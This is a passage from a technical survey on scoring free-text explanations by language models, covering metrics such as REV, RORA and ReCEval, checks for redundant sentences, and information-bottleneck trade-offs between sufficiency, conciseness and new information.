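| Human-written, plus "The answer is ..." | 0.145 | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | −0.005 | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| "The answer is ..." | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.673 |

A bare statement of the answer scores higher on REV than the facts that people supplied, but the human-written explanations score much higher on RORA. The last column shows why the three steps are necessary. "The answer is True" scores 0.673 without giving any evidence. That is nearly the highest possible score, because a scorer that has to guess between two equally likely answers has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

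The negative REV score for human-written explanations, −0.038, is a reason to doubt the measurement. Usable information can't be negative in theory, so the score must come from imperfect training or from the small test set of 229 questions.

REV does much better on ECQA, where the answer can be any phrase. Human-written explanations scored 0.284 with REV and the joined statements 0.013, compared with 1.30 and 0.325 with RORA. The vacuous joined statements therefore scored about 5% as much as the human-written explanations with REV, and 25% as much with RORA. This makes the case against REV strongest for tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as natural language inference.

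Jiang and colleagues then had four models explain the StrategyQA answers. Three people rated each explanation on the −1 to 3 scale that Chen and colleagues had used.

| Model | People | RORA | REV | Rationale Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.311 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.071 |

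RORA ranks the models in the same order as people do, whereas REV nearly reverses that order. But the much simpler Rationale Quality also produces the human order, and so does RORA without its three steps. The models differ so much in ability that almost any sensible measure should separate them. Stronger evidence for RORA is that it passes the test with restated answers, which Rationale Quality fails.

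For individual explanations, the Pearson correlation with people's ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so a RORA score is a poor guide to how people will rate a single explanation. The correlation may be low partly because the ratings combine support and new information in one number.

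RORA takes considerably more work than REV, and its results depend on the settings chosen. It misses some leaks if the threshold for them is high, and if the penalty in the third step is too strong, the scorer also unlearns the evidence and all scores fall towards zero. Jiang and colleagues found a fairly wide range of settings that worked on StrategyQA, but anyone using another dataset would have to check the settings again with restated answers. Like REV, RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

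### How many explanations add background

A simpler measure is whether an explanation gives people background knowledge that helps them answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, three online workers compared the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for each of 120 questions. They found additional background in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones.

The researchers also sorted all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set themselves. They found that 88.45% added no background, which leaves 11.55% that did. That share is lower than the workers' figure, perhaps because the researchers applied a stricter standard or because the workers were generous. Explanations that added no background include "This word is most relevant" and "discount shop retail shop". One that did is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it", for a question about a punctured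 basketball.

Other percentages from this paper are also quoted, because its abstract and introduction disagree. According to the abstract, 88% of ECQA explanations add background and 93% of CoS-E explanations do not. According to the introduction, 93% of ECQA explanations add background and 12% of CoS-E explanations do. The manual count supports the introduction's figure for CoS-E, so the abstract may have the two datasets swapped. The figures in the results tables are the ones to cite.

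An indirect test gave similar results. Workers imagined having to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background, and chose between a human-written explanation and a vacuous one that the researchers had constructed. For ECQA, they preferred the human-written explanation in 73% of 100 cases and the vacuous one in 9%. For CoS-E, they wanted neither in 92% of cases. RORA gave CoS-E's human-written explanations a score of 0.398, hardly more than the 0.325 it gave vacuous ones, which fits the workers' choices well.

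The same study shows that a gain on a prediction test can easily come from a leaked answer rather than from background. The researchers trained one copy of T5-Base without explanations and another with explanations for 5% of the training questions, then gave both copies CoS-E explanations. On the 59 questions whose explanations added background without revealing the answer, the second copy was right 59.9% of the time and the first 40.7%, a gap of about 19 percentage points, although 59 questions are too few for a precise estimate. On the 547 questions whose explanations revealed the answer and added no background, the second copy was right 89.0% of the time and the first 46.8%, a gap of about 42 points.

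### Measures since 2025

Several newer measures keep the difference in log-probability but drop the vacuous baseline. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a method for training models to reason about charts, scores reasoning by how much it raises the probability that Qwen2.5VL-72B, given the input, assigns to the correct answer. Qwen2.5VL-72B is an existing model that reads both images and text, so the scorer needs no training. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures informativeness with pointwise mutual information, a similar quantity for a single example. It measures sufficiency separately, by checking whether the reasoning leads to the same answer without the question. These formulas don't discount a restated answer, so they measure new information only if the text doesn't restate the answer.

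*RLP* (2025) largely avoids that problem by using the difference as a reward during training on ordinary text. The model writes a thought before it sees the next word, and the reward is the gain in that word's log-probability over a prediction made without a thought. The thought can't copy the word, as an explanation of a known answer could, because the model hasn't seen it yet.

Length is another possible confounder. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.895 between the usable information in explanations and their average length across seven datasets. The correlation depends heavily on two of them, a set of film-review sentences (−0.222) and a set of school mathematics problems (0.178). The information values for the other five are within 0.005 of zero. The correlation is weak evidence that longer explanations are more informative, because the film-review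 and mathematics tasks differ in much more than explanation length.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether informativeness, among other qualities, helps to identify wrong answers about images, using three models and 500 questions from each of three datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, explanations for right answers were on average only 0.004 more informative than those for wrong answers. In one example, a model gave noon as the time of day in a photograph when the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation, which mentioned a clock and described a midday sun that wasn't there, scored 1.00 for additional information. A score for whether the described details were really in the image separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an average difference of 0.106. These results agree with what Chen and colleagues found for GPT-3 and LaMDA, and they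 suggest checking whether new information is true before trusting it.

The ceiling is more of a problem with stronger scorers. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), one model checked a candidate answer against the evidence. Removing an accurate explanation changed the share of exactly correct answers by at most one percentage point on each of three datasets. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models could predict another model's answers with scores above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations then helped little, either because they contained little new information for the predictor or because it ignored them, since guessing the correct answer was easier.

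This matters especially for commonsense explanations. A current model has already learned that bacteria multiply in warm milk, so the sentence about bacteria would give it almost no usable information, even though bacteria appear in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers who want "new" to mean "absent from the input and answer" need a measure that doesn't depend on what the scorer has learned.

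One option is to have a language model rate how much new information an explanation contains. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) uses Qwen3-235B-A22B to rate explanations of whether a claim is misinformation. Each explanation gets a score from 1 to 5 for how much new knowledge it provides beyond the claim. This is quick, and the judge can in principle recognise that a fact is absent from the claim even if the fact was in its training data. But the judge could be as easy to fool as the older measures. Before relying on its scores, researchers could test whether it ranks a useful inference from the input above a restated answer and a false sentence full of new words.

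## Diagnosing redundancy: copied context, repetition and off-topic content

From a low conciseness grade alone, a developer can't tell which sentences to cut. An explanation can be redundant in three ways, each with its own check:

1. Copied context restates the question, the premise or the answer. To find it, compare each sentence with the input and the answer.
2. Self-repetition restates an earlier part of the explanation. To find it, compare the sentences with one another.
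3. Off-topic content has no bearing on why the answer is right. To find it, delete each remaining sentence and run the scorer again.

The checks work best in this order because copied and repeated sentences can distort the deletion test. All three sometimes flag sentences that should stay, so someone should read each flagged sentence before removing it.

Li and colleagues class copied context and self-repetition as "bad" and off-topic content as "middle". They apply this strictly in their flea market examples. They gave the top grade for conciseness to the explanation that the man was selling his stuff because he was moving, and the lowest grade to a version that only added one copied sentence at the start, saying that he was selling all his stuff.

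The ranking makes sense as an order for repairs, since deleting a copy loses nothing, while an aside may contain something useful. It is more doubtful as a ranking of harm, because a repeated sentence mostly wastes time, while Miller's example of the student's grades suggests that irrelevant facts can change what people conclude.

### Real examples

Li and colleagues print several explanations by OPT-13B, a 2022 language model. In one input, the premise describes a museum statue that no one seems to be looking at, the hypothesis is that tons of people are gathered around it, and the label is contradiction. OPT-13B wrote a seven-sentence explanation. One sentence repeats the prompt's statement of the label word for word, and another, "No one is looking at it", restates the premise. The last sentence goes off topic by defining inference as "a process of finding out the truth of a statement".

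Self-repetition is clearer in the explanation of why someone in the US might call a bazaar a festival. The fourth sentence, "The word bazaar is used to describe a market place," repeats the point of the second, "The bazaar is a place where people sell their goods." The remark between them, that the word comes from Arabic, is irrelevant to festivals and also wrong, since the word is Persian.

The third question is what feeling a first performance is likely to produce, and the answer is anxiety. OPT-13B's explanation began well, with the performer's uncertainty about how the audience will react. The model then wrote and answered an off-topic question about the difference between nervous and anxious performers. That answer still mentions the fear of what an audience will think, which helps to explain anxiety, so cutting everything after the first sentence would remove useful information.

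Language models newer than OPT-13B still write redundant explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o evaluate 920 of the 26,000 explanations in their dataset. When a model's explanation failed the first stage of their manual, it failed for lack of conciseness about 97% of the time for open models and 99% for closed ones. People's explanations failed mostly on coherence. One redundant explanation identified an emotional appeal meant to make a boy called Luke finish his dinner, but repeated the whole menu from the question.

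The 99% is a share of the bad explanations, which were few. These percentages also come from only the first stage of the manual, which covers just six qualities and doesn't assess evidence.

### Comparing words and sentences

The simplest check for copied context is the share of a sentence's words that also occur in the input or the answer. Another of OPT-13B's explanations is for a premise about a boy playing in sandy water and a hypothesis that he is playing in the grass. The explanation begins "The boy is playing in the sand." Five of that sentence's six distinct words are in the input, so the check would flag it.

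This is arguably a false alarm, because the sand is why the grass is wrong. The same goes for "No one is looking at it" in the statue example, which is the only useful sentence of the seven. A flagged sentence is worth keeping if it identifies the deciding fact, but not if it restates the whole input or repeats a fact already identified. OPT-13B's explanation of the boy repeats twice more that he is playing in sand, and both of those sentences can be cut.

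Li and colleagues also measure the opposite of copying. They report that the proportion of "abstract tokens" rose from 72.16% to 85.24% when their system rewrote OPT-13B's explanations, but they don't define the term precisely enough for anyone to reproduce the figures. If abstract tokens are words that don't occur in the input, these proportions should be close to their Novelty scores, but on ECQA those scores rose only from 46.87% to 49.46%. The two measures may use different samples or count different things.

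*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. One of them, Informativeness-Step, rises as the reasoning and the input match each other more closely. It is meant to reward reasoning that uses the given facts, but an explanation that copied the entire input would get nearly full marks. Despite its name, the score therefore doesn't measure new information.

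For self-repetition, they compare the meanings of steps. A model turns each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that steps with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the steps mean nearly the same thing. The score is

Repetition-Step = (1 − highest similarity between any step and an earlier one) / 2

Lower scores are worse. If the two most similar steps have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.05; if their similarity is 0.2, the score is 0.40. Only the most similar pair counts, so ten repeated sentences score no worse than one. The score can therefore detect repetition but can't measure how much there is.

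Comparing sentences with each other produces a different kind of false alarm. "Milk keeps for days at 4 °C" and "Milk keeps for hours at 20 °C" share five of their seven words (counting "°C" as one), and their embeddings would probably be similar, but the argument depends on the contrast between them. The two sentences about bazaars do repeat each other, although they share only five of ten words.

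*CoTJudger* (2026), a framework for evaluating reasoning, instead uses a language model to pair each redundant step with the earlier step it restates. The model is instructed to compare meaning, not just wording, and to treat a step with a new intermediate result as probably not redundant. That should avoid the false alarm about milk. But the model is allowed to pair a step with only one earlier step, so a closing summary of the whole argument doesn't fit the scheme well.

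### Deleting sentences

A sentence can be new and unrepeated and still contribute nothing. The deletion test removes it and checks whether the scorer still finds the answer as probable. Suppose an explanation of where Sam's milk should go has three sentences:

- A: Bacteria in fresh milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly at 4 °C.
- B: Microbes in milk grow fast in warm places and slowly in cold ones.
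- C: Bread goes stale faster in the cold.

The scorer might give these probabilities:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "refrigerator" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 80% |
| B and C (A deleted) | 80% |
| A and C (B deleted) | 80% |
| A and B (C deleted) | 80% |
| C only (A and B deleted) | 40% |
| none | 40% |

Deleting any one of the three sentences doesn't change the support for the answer, so a developer who tests them one at a time might conclude that all three are redundant. Only C is redundant regardless of which other sentences remain. A and B repeat each other, so either can be deleted, but deleting both removes all the support for the answer.

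One remedy is to make the deletions cumulative. Deleting A leaves the probability at 80%, so A stays out. Deleting B as well lowers it to 40%, so B goes back in. Deleting C then changes nothing, which leaves only B. Working backwards from C would leave A, which is the better sentence because it gives the temperatures. For a short explanation, an evaluator can try every combination, since three sentences need only eight runs.

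Useful evidence can also fail the deletion test if the scorer's baseline is already high or the explanation leaks the answer. For example, if the explanation ends with "So the milk goes in the refrigerator", the scorer may still give the answer 99% after the developer deletes all the evidence. The copied sentence then appears essential and the evidence redundant, so the check for copied context should come first.

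Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, add the steps one at a time instead of deleting them. Each step gets

information gain = log p(answer | this step and all earlier ones) − log p(answer | earlier steps)

In the milk example, A would gain 1 bit because it doubles the probability, while B and C would gain nothing. When two sentences are equivalent, the first gets all the credit, so the method doesn't wrongly count both as redundant.

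A fact may become useful only when combined with a later one. "Milk should stay below 5 °C" may not help a scorer until the scorer also reads which place is cold enough. A rule that flags any step without a positive gain would therefore wrongly flag 27.3% of human-written chains of reasoning, while catching 61–65% of chains to which researchers had added a useless step. Measuring the gain over three consecutive steps cuts the false alarms to 8.0%, but the rule then catches only 17–19% of the chains with an added useless step.

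### Long reasoning

Models trained to reason at length before answering can write dozens of steps for a simple problem. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut such reasoning off after its first step, its second and so on, each time making the model answer immediately. Their measure is

redundancy = 1 − k / N

where N is the number of steps and k is the smallest number after which the model gives the correct answer. If four steps out of 20 are enough, redundancy is 80%.

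In a study of 1,880 correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller open models, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the first of DeepSeek-R1's 86 steps was needed to answer a question about the domain of a logarithm. The rest rederived the result and raised doubts about what "log" meant. When DeepSeek-R1 converted a number between bases, however, all 45 steps were necessary.

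The definition starts at one step, so reasoning about a problem that the model can solve without any also counts as almost entirely redundant. The result also depends on the reader. When GPT-4o-mini read the same shortened reasoning and gave the answer, redundancy was only 31–60%, a drop of nearly 60 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. An explanation may therefore need text that the model that wrote it does not need to reach the answer.

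Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time. The share of critical steps, meaning those whose deletion made the answer wrong, varied with the model and the problems but never exceeded 8.9%. The remaining steps can't necessarily all be dropped together, because a calculation and its verification can each make the other unnecessary, like A and B in the milk example.

Their attempt to remove the redundancy shows that a repetition check can cut off necessary reasoning. They stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This shortened the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate figure just before the final calculation.

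They attribute the excess to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their simplified mathematical model, it is never worth stopping before the problem is solved, because another attempt carries no penalty and might succeed. This explains why such training doesn't discourage padding, but the mathematical model assumes that extra reasoning can't do damage. Yet the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for some of the shorter ones. Harder problems probably account for part of the gap.

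### Damaging good explanations on purpose

Before trusting a redundancy detector, a developer should test it on explanations known to contain redundancy. The easiest way is to add redundancy to copies of good explanations and check whether the detector scores the copies worse than the originals.

Li and colleagues built MixExpl, a collection of 8,440 damaged explanations, to train their rewriting system. Two of the five operations they used to damage explanations are also useful for diagnosing redundancy. Repetition duplicates a whole sentence or a run of one to four words. Infilling adds relevant-sounding but inessential material, either by retrieving a similar sentence from another explanation or by having a language model expand an existing one. The other three operations replace content, add or remove negation, and shuffle sentences, so they mainly damage sufficiency.

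In one MixExpl example, the original explanation is that water makes people wet in the shower. The damaged version attributes the wetness to a high level of chlorine in the water. This version is longer but also wrong, so a detector could flag it for the error rather than for redundancy. Each MixExpl example combines two to four types of operation, but it's better to test a detector with one operation at a time. MixExpl also has no operation for copied context, though it's easy to write a program that inserts the question and answer as a statement.

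Prasad and colleagues damaged human-written reasoning with one operation at a time and used Somers' D to measure how well a detector distinguished damaged from undamaged texts. Across all pairs of one damaged and one undamaged text, Somers' D is the share the detector ranks correctly minus the share it ranks the wrong way round. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Without ties, a score of 0.66 means that the detector ranks 83% of the pairs correctly.

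| Detector | Exact repetition | Paraphrased repetition | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs shared with the input (ROUGE-2) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ROSCOE's repetition scores | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| ReCEval's information gain | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Embeddings are best at detecting exact copies, but information gain is clearly better at detecting irrelevant sentences, which may not resemble anything else in the text. This supports using a different check for each type of redundancy.

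Deliberate damage is easier to detect than natural errors. Across all error types, Golovneva and colleagues' best scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 on six datasets with deliberate damage, but from 0.54 to 0.82 on five datasets where people had marked the errors in models' reasoning. Passing a test on deliberate damage is therefore a minimum requirement.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. For one of the scores, a threshold of about 0.95 separated damaged from undamaged reasoning on science questions, but would have flagged almost every text in a commonsense dataset, including the undamaged ones. Developers need to reset the threshold for each task.

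### Ruling out the wrong options

People disagree about whether an explanation should discuss the options it rejects. One CommonsenseQA question asks what is always a risk in baseball, as in other sports, and the answer is injury. GPT-3's explanation, which Li and colleagues reprint, first combines the question and answer into a statement, then spends four more sentences saying that errors, happiness, sore muscles and fun are not risks in baseball.

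The sentence about happiness is baffling unless the rater can see the answer options and tell that it at least addresses a choice someone might make. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues' raters couldn't see the options, which probably explains why ECQA's refutations of the wrong ones looked like padding to them.

In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), five people rated each of 3,500 explanations with the answer options visible. They judged separately whether each explanation contained unnecessary information and whether it was contrastive, meaning that it made the difference between the answers clear. They considered 96% of the ECQA explanations contrastive and found unnecessary information in only 11%. For hand-written explanations of questions with two options, the figures were 95% and 1%. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues marked down one of their examples, which also goes through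 the options one by one, for implausible evidence, not for lack of conciseness.

But an explanation can score well without contrast. Only 1% of GPT-3.5's explanations for CommonsenseQA were contrastive, yet they averaged 3.20 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.05 for ECQA. The raters considered 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations well written and only 57% of ECQA's, so the comparison isn't a fair test of contrast.

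A reasonable rule is to keep a sentence about a rejected option if the reader can see that option and the sentence gives a reason against it. This rule would keep "The cupboard is at room temperature, where bacteria multiply quickly" but cut "The cupboard is not the right place for milk", which gives no reason. It would also cut all four of GPT-3's denials about baseball, because they give no reasons either. Two of them are false, since players do make errors and get sore muscles.

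Separate questions are also more reliable here. In Brassard and colleagues' study, raters agreed more about contrast (Krippendorff's alpha 0.78) than about unnecessary information (0.43). The best of the 13 language models tested correlated with the majority of human raters at 0.95 on contrast, but only 0.54 on unnecessary information. A language-model judge may therefore be good enough to detect contrast, but people should decide whether that contrast is padding.

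### Conciseness and length

Counting words is much simpler than any of these checks. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses word counts to grade short texts that describe how features such as living area affected a model's prediction of a house price. The limit is a chosen maximum number of words per feature, multiplied by the number of features. A text within the limit scores 4, a text at least twice the limit scores 0, and the grade falls steadily in between. With two features and ten words for each, 20 words would score 4, 30 would score 2 and 40 would score 0.

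They assume that people prefer shorter texts, all else being equal. This is reasonable for their task because the number of facts is known in advance and a separate completeness grade penalises omissions. A free-text explanation has no fixed list of facts, so there is no obvious length limit to set. A repetitive explanation such as "Milk milk milk" would also get full marks for conciseness under almost any limit.

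Brassard and colleagues' ratings are good evidence against judging redundancy by length alone. They found unnecessary information in 41% of the CoS-E explanations and 11% of the ECQA ones, although ECQA's are about seven times as long on average. ECQA's creators had reported a similar advantage, but this comparison comes from a different team. Bad grammar doesn't seem to explain CoS-E's higher rate, because raters still found unnecessary information in 44% of the CoS-E explanations whose fluency GPT-3.5 had improved.

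## Why the criteria can pull against one another

An editor can normally cut copied, repeated and off-topic sentences from an explanation without removing anything useful to the reader. After that, every further cut removes something useful, so the editor has to decide how much evidence to give up for a shorter text.

Researchers often formalise this decision with the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999 for compressing a message while keeping what it reveals about a chosen target. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak apply it to explanations. On their account, the best explanation Z is the one that maximises

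I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. The first term is the amount of information the explanation gives about the answer, and it stands for sufficiency. I(X;Z) is the amount of information about the input that the explanation retains, and keeping it low stands for conciseness. β is the price of each retained bit. At a price of zero, a complete copy of the input is as good as any explanation made from it. At a price of 1 or more, no explanation beats an empty one, because a text made from the input can't contain more information about the answer than about the input itself. New information has no term in the formula.

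Other papers use the symbols differently. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, attach β to the answer term, so a high β favours sufficiency. *IIB-LPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, does the same. Li and colleagues compress a draft explanation instead of the input, and use the question and answer together as the target. A sentence copied from the question is very informative about that target, so their formula alone gives little reason to remove it.

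### Where the trade-off begins

Mutual information is an average over many questions, but one question is enough to show how the trade-off works. Suppose Sam can put the milk on a shelf in the refrigerator, on a rack inside the refrigerator door, on a shelf in the cupboard or on a rack inside the cupboard door. If all four places seem equally likely to someone who has read the question, that reader needs 2 bits to settle on the refrigerator shelf. The explanation has four sentences:

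| Sentence | Words | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The question is where in the kitchen Sam should put the carton of fresh milk. | 15 | 0 |
| Bacteria in milk multiply quickly at room temperature and slowly when cold. | 12 | 1 |
| Sam's bread will go stale faster in the cold. | 9 | 0 |
| A full carton may fall when someone swings the door. | 10 | 1 |

The sentence about bacteria rules out both places in the cupboard, and the sentence about the carton rules out both door racks. Each halves the number of options, so each provides 1 bit of information.

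The explanation has 46 words. Deleting the restated question and the remark about bread leaves 22 words, which still give 2 bits. Deleting either of the two remaining sentences leaves 10 or 12 words and only 1 bit, so the reader has to guess between two places. Sufficiency and conciseness therefore start to conflict at 22 words, once the redundancy is gone.

How much of the explanation to keep depends on the penalty per word. Any penalty above zero is enough to cut the two useless sentences. At 0.05 bits per word, the other two sentences, 22 words in total, incur a penalty of 1.1 bits and provide 2 bits of information, so both stay. At 0.09, the sentence about bacteria incurs 1.08 bits, slightly more than it provides, and should be cut, while the one about the carton incurs 0.9 and stays. Above 0.1, both should be cut. The right penalty depends on how busy the reader is and how much harm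 a wrong guess would do, so it has to be chosen outside the formula.

The minimum of 22 words applies only to an editor who deletes whole sentences. Rewording can shorten the explanation further, since the three words "Warm milk spoils" can replace the sentence about bacteria if the reader doesn't need to know why.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives a formal reason why the first cuts are free. It splits the retained information into a relevant and an irrelevant part:

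I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z | Y)

The last term is the information the explanation retains about the input that is irrelevant to the answer. Reducing this term removes no information about the answer. Once it reaches zero, any further reduction in I(X;Z) removes an equal amount of information about the answer.

*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that if a summary of the input keeps everything relevant to the target, compressing the summary offers exactly the same trade-offs as compressing the original. Leaving the bread and rice out of the question about Sam's milk therefore doesn't change how good a short explanation can be.

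### Conflicts between pairs of criteria

Sufficiency conflicts with conciseness because each step of an argument takes words. In the example, cutting sentences weakens the support for the answer gradually, since each useful sentence helps by itself. Other explanations can lose all their support when one step is cut. Suppose an explanation consists of two facts, that milk must stay below 5 °C and that only the refrigerator shelf is that cold. A reader who doesn't know the temperatures and gets only the first fact may have no idea which place to choose.

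New information conflicts with conciseness because background adds words that some readers don't need. For a child who needs both useful sentences about the milk, 22 words is as short as the explanation can be. A food scientist has already ruled out the cupboard, so the 10 words about the carton are a complete explanation for her, and the 12 words about bacteria are padding. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that the information value of extracts also depends strongly on the task and on the model or person that processes them.

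Feldhus and colleagues propose a conversational agent that would get around this conflict by keeping track of what the user knows, filling the most gaps with the fewest statements, and leaving everything else to follow-up questions. The design seems sensible but is untested. Someone writing a single explanation for many readers can't adapt it to each one, and must either tell some of them what they already know or leave out what others need.

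New information can also conflict with sufficiency, because an added fact may be irrelevant or wrong. One of Li and colleagues' sample explanations for the two men in army clothing is "He is wearing an army shirt. He is a member of the army." They rated it as new but wrong as evidence for the neutral label, since being in the army doesn't settle whether a man is fat. Rewarding a system for new information alone would encourage additions like this.

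The conflict is sharper in natural language inference, where all the evidence may be in the input. In another input from Li and colleagues, the premise describes a young couple riding on a bus with the boy's arm around the girl, and the hypothesis is that the couple are in their parents' car. The label is contradiction, and a good explanation would be "The couple cannot be on a bus and in a car." It has to mention both the bus and the car because the contradiction is between them. Only three of its ten distinct words ("cannot", "be" and "and") are missing from the input, so its Novelty score is 30%. Adding that buses have more seats than cars would raise the score but make the explanation worse.

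Novelty is generally lower for this task. Across Li and colleagues' six systems, it ranged from 25% to 32% on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, compared with 47% to 55% on ECQA's commonsense questions. But raters' average scores for new information were similar on the two datasets, ranging from 2.26 to 2.84 out of 3 on e-SNLI and from 2.26 to 2.76 on ECQA. The raters presumably counted inferences from the input as new. By that definition, the sentence about the bus and the car can be both new and sufficient, and much of the conflict disappears. The conflict remains if "new" means new facts or new words.

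### What the formula gets wrong

If the question determines its answer, the bare answer scores best as an explanation under the formula. "On the refrigerator shelf" gives both bits in four words and retains nothing irrelevant, so it beats the 22-word explanation however the formula weights the trade-off. That would be a good result in signal compression, but in an explanation it is answer leakage, which the formula can't distinguish from evidence. Any study that uses the information bottleneck therefore needs a separate precaution against leakage.

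Length is also a poor substitute for I(X;Z). Zahedzadeh and Bahrak acknowledge that they can't compute I(X;Z) for large language models, so they use the reduction in length instead. They argue that verbose explanations increase I(X;Z). This is true of copied context, but self-repetition leaves I(X;Z) unchanged because a repeated sentence adds no information. Off-topic content may leave it unchanged too, because random noise doesn't add to mutual information, as *Domain Feature Collapse* points out. For example, adding the same paragraph about cricket to every explanation would make them all longer without raising I(X;Z). The formula therefore penalises only copied context, whereas a length limit discourages all three kinds of redundancy and the inclusion of evidence as well.

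In *Reasoning as Compression*, Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) work out what assumption makes penalizing length equivalent to penalizing information. They study the reasoning that models write before answering, mostly on mathematics problems. The two penalties are equivalent if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely at every point. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token would then carry 16 bits, and the word "the" would carry as much information as the number that decides the problem.

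One alternative to a length penalty is to penalize each token by its surprise, meaning how improbable it is under a language model that hasn't seen the question. A small reasoning model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained with each kind of penalty. Two versions that wrote about equally long reasoning were then compared, averaging 5,113 tokens with the surprise-based penalty and 5,224 with the length penalty. Average accuracy was 49.9% with the surprise-based penalty and 46.0% with the length penalty, so what remains in the text affects accuracy even when the length is about the same. For a second model, DLER-1.5B, the gain from the surprise-based penalty was 1.6 points.

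It is less clear why Massoli and colleagues' penalty works. Stock phrases and repetitions are easy to predict, so they should incur little penalty under this measure. Yet DeepScaleR-1.5B's reasoning contained 7.5 phrases that signal redundancy per 1,000 tokens, down from 12.2 in the most accurate version trained on length alone. When they varied the penalty's strength on one set of competition problems, moderate settings preserved most of the accuracy, and extreme ones caused a clear drop. This resembles the milk example, although a model's reasoning is mainly there to help it reach an answer and only incidentally informs a reader.

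Massoli and colleagues also object to the first term of the formula, I(Z;Y), because it assumes that whoever predicts the answer sees only Z. A model that has finished reasoning can still use the question, and so can a person who reads an explanation. The paper therefore replaces the term with I(Z;Y | X), which measures what Z adds for someone who already has X. This corrects a fault in the original formula, which gives credit for restating the question because the question itself carries information about the answer. The new term is zero for an explanation that only restates the question.

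Taken literally, however, the new term gives every other explanation nothing as well, if the explainer works from the input alone and Y is the correct answer. The reason is the data processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state as

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

for any function t. Processing the input can't create Shannon information about the answer. An ideal reader who knows how questions and answers go together, and who can compute anything, would learn nothing from the sentence about bacteria or from any other explanation computed from the question. Massoli and colleagues' training works anyway because it rewards the correct answers of a particular model, which can do better with written reasoning than without it.

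"New information" makes sense only for a reader with limited knowledge or computing power. Usable information accounts for these limits, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as relative to the observer. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that processing can make existing information more usable but can't create any.

An explainer with another source of facts, such as a system that looks things up or takes measurements, can give even the ideal reader new information. If someone opens Sam's refrigerator and finds that it has broken down, they have learned something that nobody could have worked out from the question.

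### Why the scores can rise together

A trade-off can also be hard to see in human ratings because the criteria overlap. On Li and colleagues' questionnaire, for example, an explanation that only copies its input gets the lowest rating for new information, sufficiency and conciseness.

Their guidelines contain 14 rated explanations. Four of them add nothing new, and all four also have the lowest rating on the other two criteria. The remaining ten are more mixed:

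| | Concise | Not concise |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 4 | 1 |
| Not sufficient | 2 | 3 |

Among these ten, the correlation between sufficiency and conciseness is 0.41. Including the four copies raises it to 0.56. The exact figures mean little because Li and colleagues chose the examples for teaching, but pure copies should raise the correlation in other sets of explanations too.

When a system copies its input less often, its overall scores can rise even if its other explanations are less often sufficient. Suppose an old system copies the input in 40 of its 100 explanations, and a new system that writes shorter explanations does so in 10 of 100. Of the explanations that aren't copies, 50% are sufficient for the old system and only 40% for the new one. The overall share of sufficient explanations rises from 30% to 36%, and the share with new information may rise from 60% to 90%. Someone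 who saw only these totals would conclude that brevity had done no harm. A fairer comparison would report the share of copies separately and then compare the two systems on inputs where neither copied.

### Trade-offs in extracts

The trade-off between sufficiency and conciseness is easier to measure for extracts, because a researcher can count the selected words or sentences and nobody can add or reword anything. Paranjape and colleagues trained one part of a model to select sentences and another to predict the answer from only those sentences. The model kept about 20% of the sentences for FEVER, where the task is to check claims against a text, 25% for MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, and 40% for film reviews. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a figure out of 100:

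| Text available to the predictor | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 |
| Sentences selected by people | 91.8 | 76.6 | 97.0 |
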